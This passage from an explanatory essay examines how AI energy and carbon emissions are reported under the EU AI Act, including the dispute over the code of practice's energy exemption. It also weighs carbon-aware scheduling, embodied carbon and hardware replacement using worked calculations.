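These disclosures are voluntary, and each developer chooses what to count. The EU has made a narrower kind of reporting compulsory. Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform a wide range of tasks) to keep up-to-date technical documentation. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in its guide *Energy and resource efficiency* that a provider that does not know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used.

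Providers do not have to publish any of this documentation. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, and to national authorities. Both must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a separate set of documents, which need not mention energy. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, but not of their electricity use.

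Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source license if the provider also publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Llama probably does not qualify at any size, because Meta's license requires companies with over 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licenses with user thresholds.

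The exemption partly conflicts with one of Wu's arguments. Wu and colleagues say that open models spread the emissions of one training run over users worldwide, who would otherwise train their own models. That is a reason to encourage open release, but also to want good data on open models, since so many people rely on the same run.

Lawmakers wanted the law to go further than it does. Euronews (2024) reported that Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector AI policy, told an event that energy had come up in the negotiations but that "it was hardly possible to measure it". The lack of standards that Wu complained about in 2023 thus helped keep the law vague.

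Wu's two papers and the HiPEAC interview do not mention the Act, so the comparison below should not be taken as Wu's view of it. (Wu has had some part in policy discussions, as one of the planners of a 2024 workshop at the US National Academies on data-center electricity.)

| | Wu and colleagues' proposal | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Carbon | Energy |
| Training or use | Both | Not specified |
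| Embodied carbon | Included | Not included |
| Who sees the figure | The public | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Method | None fixed; hardware, machine count and running time as a first step | None fixed; estimates from computing resources allowed |
| Who reports | Authors of all papers, developers of all new models | Providers of general-purpose models, except some open ones |

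The EU AI Act requires less than Wu proposes on almost every point. The most serious difference is confidentiality, because Wu wants readers to be able to compare models, and documentation that only a regulator can request does not help them do that.

A company can lower its reported carbon emissions by buying clean-power certificates, but not its kilowatt-hours. Llama 4's training emissions are either 1,999 tonnes or zero depending on the accounting method, while its electricity use is the same under both. Wu and colleagues prefer carbon as a metric because it measures the harm more directly, and because a more efficient machine can emit more if it runs on a dirtier grid. If a company disclosed both energy use and location, readers could calculate the operational carbon themselves.

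The Act's scope also excludes much of the computing that Wu has studied. Facebook's recommendation models are not general-purpose, so their training emissions and resource use would not appear in documentation under Article 53. According to the 2024 paper, training such a model causes on average more than four times the emissions of training the translation model. Meta's three largest recommendation tasks need up to three times the training resources of a large language model.

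### The dispute over missing data

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, to help providers comply. Meta declined to sign it, but the Act still binds the company. The code includes a form for documenting models. The Green Software Foundation says the form covers energy for training and, where applicable, inference. But for inference, providers enter the amount of computation in a test task, because the energy depends on whose hardware runs the model. The Foundation also notes that providers can leave out the energy figure if they lack "critical information from compute or hardware provider".

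Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who had followed the Act through the legislative process, objected within three weeks. He said the exemption created a major loophole and violated the Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). By the end of October, he had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In the complaint, he argues that the exemption makes the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

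Lagodinsky has the stronger textual argument. Annex XI already lets a developer who does not know the energy consumption estimate it from the computing resources used, and requires the developer to document those resources. A company that rents its machines may not know their power draw or the data center's overhead, so its estimate could be well off. But it normally knows which chips it rented and for how long, and that was enough for Meta to produce a figure for Llama 3. The AI Office would learn more from an uncertain estimate with its method attached than from no estimate.

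The Commission gave Lagodinsky a procedural reply, saying that its role was to decide whether the code as a whole was adequate and that it could not amend individual parts. Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the code general validity across the EU. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She asked the Commission to respond on the energy requirements, explain more clearly why it could not assess individual elements of the code, and give its reasoning on an implementing act (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

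Anjinho closed the inquiry in October 2026. The outcome was mild, judging by the title of the European Ombudsman's notice, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). An Ombudsman cannot strike out part of a code or order the Commission to do so, so the Commission decides what to do next.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 4, have until August 2027 to comply. The procedure for fines was still in draft in October. Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). But fines will do little to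 improve energy data while providers can choose their own method or invoke the code's exemption.

### A common method and a possible label

The Commission has begun work on a measurement method. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) reported that it opened a consultation in April 2026, running until 15 May, to inform a study on the Act's energy objectives. According to Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*, the intended results are a measurement framework and, potentially, an energy and emissions label.

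The consultation covered both training and use, addressing a point that Annex XI leaves open. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission also says that a full picture of efficiency and carbon footprint requires data on computing resources and hardware as well as electricity consumption. This is close to the minimum that Wu and colleagues asked researchers for in 2021, plus metered electricity. Hardware details would also let the AI Office roughly estimate embodied carbon, although the Act does not require an estimate.

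Article 53 empowers the Commission to set out how providers should measure and calculate energy use, so that their documentation is "comparable and verifiable". It could do this without amending the Act. However, MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for a label under the Act. A compulsory label would therefore need other legislation. This matters for Wu's proposal because the label is the part that the public would see. By August 2028 the Commission must also report on progress toward standards for energy-efficient model development, and consider whether binding measures are needed.

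Rules for data centers are developing separately and face the same conflict over secrecy. In September 2026 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The complaint objects that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centers secret, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*. The Commission has since proposed a common rating scheme for data centers, and a consultation on minimum performance standards is open until 14 December, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Rating a data center would be closer to Wu's wish for equipment that discloses how green it is than anything in the AI Act, but it would not show how much of the building's electricity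 went into any one model.

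## Cleaner scheduling and longer-lived hardware

Publishing emissions figures reduces emissions only if companies then change how they work. Most start by improving efficiency, which Wu supports, but the 2021 Facebook study gives reasons to doubt that efficiency alone is enough.

### Efficiency and rising demand

Facebook's half-yearly cuts of 20% in the power footprint of its AI would compound to 59% over two years. Wu and colleagues report a smaller net saving for the period, 28.5% in the body of the 2021 paper and 25.8% in its summary, which they attribute to the growth of the company's AI systems. Their chart compares power use with and without the optimizations, and the company's electricity demand for AI still rose over the period.

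Total power use can rise despite efficiency gains because computing capacity is also growing. Facebook's capacity for training AI grew 2.9-fold in 18 months, or about 43% every six months. If the power needed per unit of capacity fell by 20% every six months, total power use would still rise by about 14% over each of those periods.

Wu and colleagues call this an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper and so raises total consumption. Facebook's figures show growth alongside efficiency, but not that efficiency caused the growth, because the company might have expanded its AI anyway. Efficiency has also limited growth in energy use before. In their 2024 paper, Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's data centers used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, although they ran 550% more computing instances. But electricity use at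 Google, Meta and Microsoft at least doubled between 2017 and 2021.

If a company's demand grows faster than its efficiency, it can cut emissions only by using cleaner electricity or by getting more work out of each machine it buys.

### Choosing when and where to compute

Carbon-aware scheduling means moving computing to times or places where electricity is cleaner. A scheduler holds back work that can wait, such as training runs or video processing, until wind or solar output rises. Wu and colleagues say that 5 to 15% of the world's renewable generation goes to waste because grid operators switch off wind and solar farms when supply exceeds demand. A job that runs on this surplus adds almost no emissions.

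Computing jobs can be delayed until cleaner electricity is available only if they can wait, which rules out a chatbot's answer. The data center also needs spare servers, because delayed work piles up in the clean hours. Moving a job to another region requires having its data there, which data protection law may forbid. At the end of 2024, Wu and colleagues wrote that existing software systems did not yet support flexible shifting, and they wanted developers to be able to mark which programs or functions can wait.

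Manufacturing spare servers causes emissions, which may outweigh the savings from using cleaner electricity. *Carbon Explorer* (Acun, Maeng and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that Wu helped build to find the best balance. The tool uses hourly records of the power that Meta's US data centers draw and of wind and solar output on their local grids. It compares combinations of new wind and solar farms, batteries and extra servers, and picks the one with the lowest lifecycle carbon, including emissions from making the equipment. It also moves flexible jobs from the dirtiest hours of the day to the cleanest until it runs out of flexible jobs or free servers.

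The main measure is coverage, the share of a data center's electricity demand that wind and solar meet hour by hour. In two regions that Acun and colleagues examined, Meta's clean-power investments achieved only 46% and 51% coverage, even though they helped the company claim net zero over the year. Building more wind and solar farms brings diminishing returns. In Oregon, going from 95% to 99.9% coverage takes more than five times the investment needed to reach 95%.

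Across 13 locations, the lowest-carbon designs with only wind and solar farms reach 37 to 97% coverage. Adding batteries raises the range to 82 to 100%. Scheduling without batteries increases coverage by 1 to 22% according to the paper's introduction, or 1 to 21% according to its results, and requires 6 to 76% more servers. With both batteries and scheduling, full coverage is the lowest-carbon choice in five regions, and coverage exceeds 99% in all the others except Oregon. In Oregon, making the equipment needed to reach full coverage would emit more carbon than the cleaner electricity would save.

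Acun and colleagues estimate that batteries and scheduling together can cut a data center's total carbon by 15 to 65%. They also say that batteries cut it by an order of magnitude in every region, which is hard to reconcile with 65%. Their estimate assumes that 40% of the work can wait, a share taken from Google's records. At Meta, offline data processing made up only about 7.5% of workloads, and 87% of that could wait more than four hours. Training adds to the flexible share, but the paper does not give a total for Meta. The tool works from past data, whereas a real scheduler needs forecasts.

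### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a server draws 1 kW all year, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours, and shifting its work requires 20% more servers. Making each server emits 2,000 kg, and each lasts four years, so the extra hardware adds 0.2 × 2,000 ÷ 4 = 100 kg a year. If shifting lowers the average carbon intensity of the electricity by 40 grams per kilowatt-hour, it saves 350 kg a year, for a net reduction of 250 kg. A 10-gram drop saves only 88 kg, so total emissions rise. Shifting reduces total emissions only if the drop exceeds about 11 grams per kilowatt-hour.

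The power that spare servers draw while idle can cause more emissions than manufacturing them. Many servers use over 30% of their peak power when idle. If the extra machines are left on at that level, they use about 530 kilowatt-hours a year. On a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that cuts the net saving from 250 kg to about 40 kg. Acun and colleagues therefore call for servers that draw little power when idle.

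AI servers have a lower break-even point because they draw a lot of power relative to the carbon embodied in them. Making a server with eight Nvidia H100 cards emits up to about 3,600 kg, but the cards alone draw 5.6 kW at their rated power. With the same 20% of spares and four-year life, shifting breaks even at less than 4 grams per kilowatt-hour. The larger obstacle is money, since AI chips are expensive to leave idle. In 2024 Wu and colleagues listed shifting work in time among the measures that can lower emissions but don't lower a data center's total cost and may raise it.

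### How much shifting saves in practice

Estimated savings fall sharply once researchers add practical limits. *On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting* (2023) points out that earlier research measured the potential of shifting only in narrow settings.

A newer simulation, *OpenDC-STEAM* (2026), finds that delaying work saves little carbon. It tests three sets of real computing jobs with carbon data from 158 regions. Delay cuts operational carbon by an average of 2.06%, 0.74% and 2.85% for the three sets, and by more than 5% in the best cases. For one set, the average job finishes 14 hours late. Earlier research reported cuts of up to 40%, partly because it looked only at the jobs and left out the servers that sit idle while jobs wait.

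On a grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, a 2.85% cut saves about 11 grams per kilowatt-hour, which only just offsets the emissions from the extra hardware in the 1 kW example. A 0.74% cut saves about 3 grams, which is not enough even for the AI server. These results make it hard to justify buying servers just to delay work, though a company with idle machines could still use them. If many data centers follow the same carbon forecast, they may also move their work to the same few hours or regions and strain the grids there.

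Trials with AI hardware have so far aimed instead to help grids through hours of peak demand. In Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI cut the power draw of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours while keeping the jobs within agreed performance limits. That year, Google agreed with two US utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce its machine-learning work when their grids are under strain.

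These projects suggest that at least some AI work is flexible enough to shift, but the effect on carbon is small. Cutting power by 25% for three hours moves about 3% of a day's electricity use, so emissions would fall by only around 3% even if the cluster made up the lost work entirely on carbon-free power. Flexibility may also help a data center get a grid connection sooner, which would add to total demand.

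### The sunk-carbon argument

Embodied carbon matters when a company decides how many servers to buy, but some metrics for choosing which server should run a job also count it. In *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy*, Bashir, Gohil and colleagues (2024) argue that this is a mistake, because the emissions from making a server have already happened and scheduling can't undo them. Their example is a small data center in Sweden with two servers. The figures are in grams of CO2 per unit of performance per year.

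| | Older server | Newer server |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied carbon | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Operational carbon | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Sum for this server | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| Total for the data center if this server does the work | 1.39 | 1.12 |

Software Carbon Intensity, the ISO standard, scores each server by the sum in the third row, so a scheduler that follows it chooses the older machine. But the company owns both servers, so their combined embodied carbon is 0.56 grams whichever one runs. The older server uses more electricity, so choosing it makes the data center's total 24% higher.

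Bashir and colleagues also studied 740 servers at MIT, where scheduling by the standard raised total emissions by nearly 30% in the worst case. The choice of metric makes no difference when all servers are busy or all are idle. The simplified case study counts only the carbon embodied in processors and assigns each job to a server once instead of replaying a year of real work.

This objection doesn't apply to Carbon Explorer, which counts embodied carbon when deciding what to buy, and Bashir and colleagues agree that purchasing decisions should include it. The objection does limit the use of embodied carbon per useful hour, which the 2021 study assigns to each task. That figure suits a report but can mislead a scheduler. Customers may still have reason to see it, because if they steadily book more machines, the cloud company will eventually buy more.

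An earlier paper objects to adding embodied and operational carbon together at all. Bashir, Irwin and Shenoy (2023), in *On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon*, point out that one company's embodied carbon is another company's operational carbon. In their example, five companies in a supply chain each emit 100 kg, and each also counts its suppliers' emissions. Their reports add up to 1,500 kg, three times what they emitted. (The paper prints 1,400 and 400 kg, apparently a slip in addition.)

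This double counting arises only when someone adds up several companies' reports. The last company's total of 500 kg is correct, and a buyer choosing between two servers needs that kind of total. Bashir and colleagues make a better point about uneven comparisons, in which researchers count the carbon embodied in solar farms and batteries but not in the grid's power plants. Carbon Explorer seems to avoid this problem, because its figures for grid electricity include 11 grams per kilowatt-hour even for wind, which burns no fuel.

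### Busier and longer-lived machines

Companies can also spread the emissions from making a machine over more work. Facebook's research GPUs were mostly 30 to 50% busy, so they could have done more. Wu and colleagues estimate that raising GPU utilization to 80%, apparently from 20%, would cut the total footprint of the company's translation model by a factor of three. Companies can run several jobs on the same chip, although this may use more electricity. They can also reassign servers when demand is low. Facebook could free up to 25% of its web servers at off-peak times for other jobs, including AI training.

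Wu's papers recommend both high utilization and carbon-aware scheduling, but the two conflict. A fleet that is busy around the clock has no free servers to take on extra work when wind power is plentiful. Spare servers provide that capacity but increase the embodied carbon per task. Carbon Explorer can weigh spare servers against cleaner power, but the best balance depends on the local grid and on how much of the work can wait.

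To make hardware last longer, Wu and colleagues propose modular machines, so that a company can replace one component without scrapping the rest. They also want to make equipment easier to repair and to recover metals from what remains. In their December 2024 article, they ask what computers would look like if designers planned for disposal from the start.

As chips wear out, they can also make silent errors, which corrupt a calculation without stopping it. The 2021 paper suggests building AI software that tolerates such faults and giving the most important parts of a chip extra protection, so that companies do not have to discard a whole system because of a few defects.

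Meta has adopted much of this thinking. Its design principles for data-center hardware, published in October 2025, include modularity, reuse, retrofitting, less material, lower-carbon materials and longer service life. Meta says they can reduce both emissions and cost, so they are easier to adopt than spare servers, which add cost.

### When to replace a machine

Longer life does not always lower emissions, because a new machine may save enough electricity to repay the carbon from making it. Wu and colleagues say that the best time to replace hardware depends on its design and on how much more efficient the new model is. The sunk-carbon argument applies here as well. The old machine's embodied carbon no longer matters, but the new machine's does, because the company can still avoid it. The time needed to repay it is

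payback in years = embodied carbon of the new machine ÷ (electricity saved per year × carbon intensity)

The table gives two illustrative cases. In both, the new server does the same work with 30% less electricity. The old ordinary server draws 1 kW, and its replacement has 2,000 kg of embodied carbon. The old AI server has eight GPUs that together draw 5.6 kW, and its replacement has 3,600 kg of embodied carbon.

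| Carbon intensity (grams per kWh) | Payback, ordinary server | Payback, AI server |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 135 (Google's market-based figure for 2023) | 5.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 50 | 15 years | 4.9 years |

Keeping an ordinary server longer makes sense on a clean grid but not on a dirty one. The case for keeping AI servers longer is weaker because they use so much electricity. Even on a grid that emits only 50 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity saved by replacing an AI server can offset, within five years, the emissions from making the new one.

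Companies now plan to use their hardware for about five or six years. Google assumed six years in its study of its AI chips. In January 2025, Meta raised the accounting life of certain servers to 5.5 years, while Amazon cut that of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. If companies considered only carbon emissions, they would replace AI servers on a typical grid sooner than this and keep ordinary servers on a very clean grid longer.

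The payback calculation assumes that the company retires the old machine. If the company keeps it running alongside the new one, as it may when demand is growing fast, electricity use rises. The calculation also leaves out metal use and electronic waste, which increase with every replacement, however clean the grid is.

Old servers could provide the spare capacity that carbon-aware scheduling needs, since keeping them requires almost no new manufacturing. A job that uses one kilowatt-hour on a new server would cause 400 grams of emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. An old server that uses 43% more electricity for the same job would cause about 16 grams on wind power. The old servers would have to stay off when clean power was unavailable, and they would still take up space and power connections. Wu and colleagues describe power capacity as the limiting factor for large-scale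 computing, which gives companies a strong reason to use every available megawatt for their newest chips.
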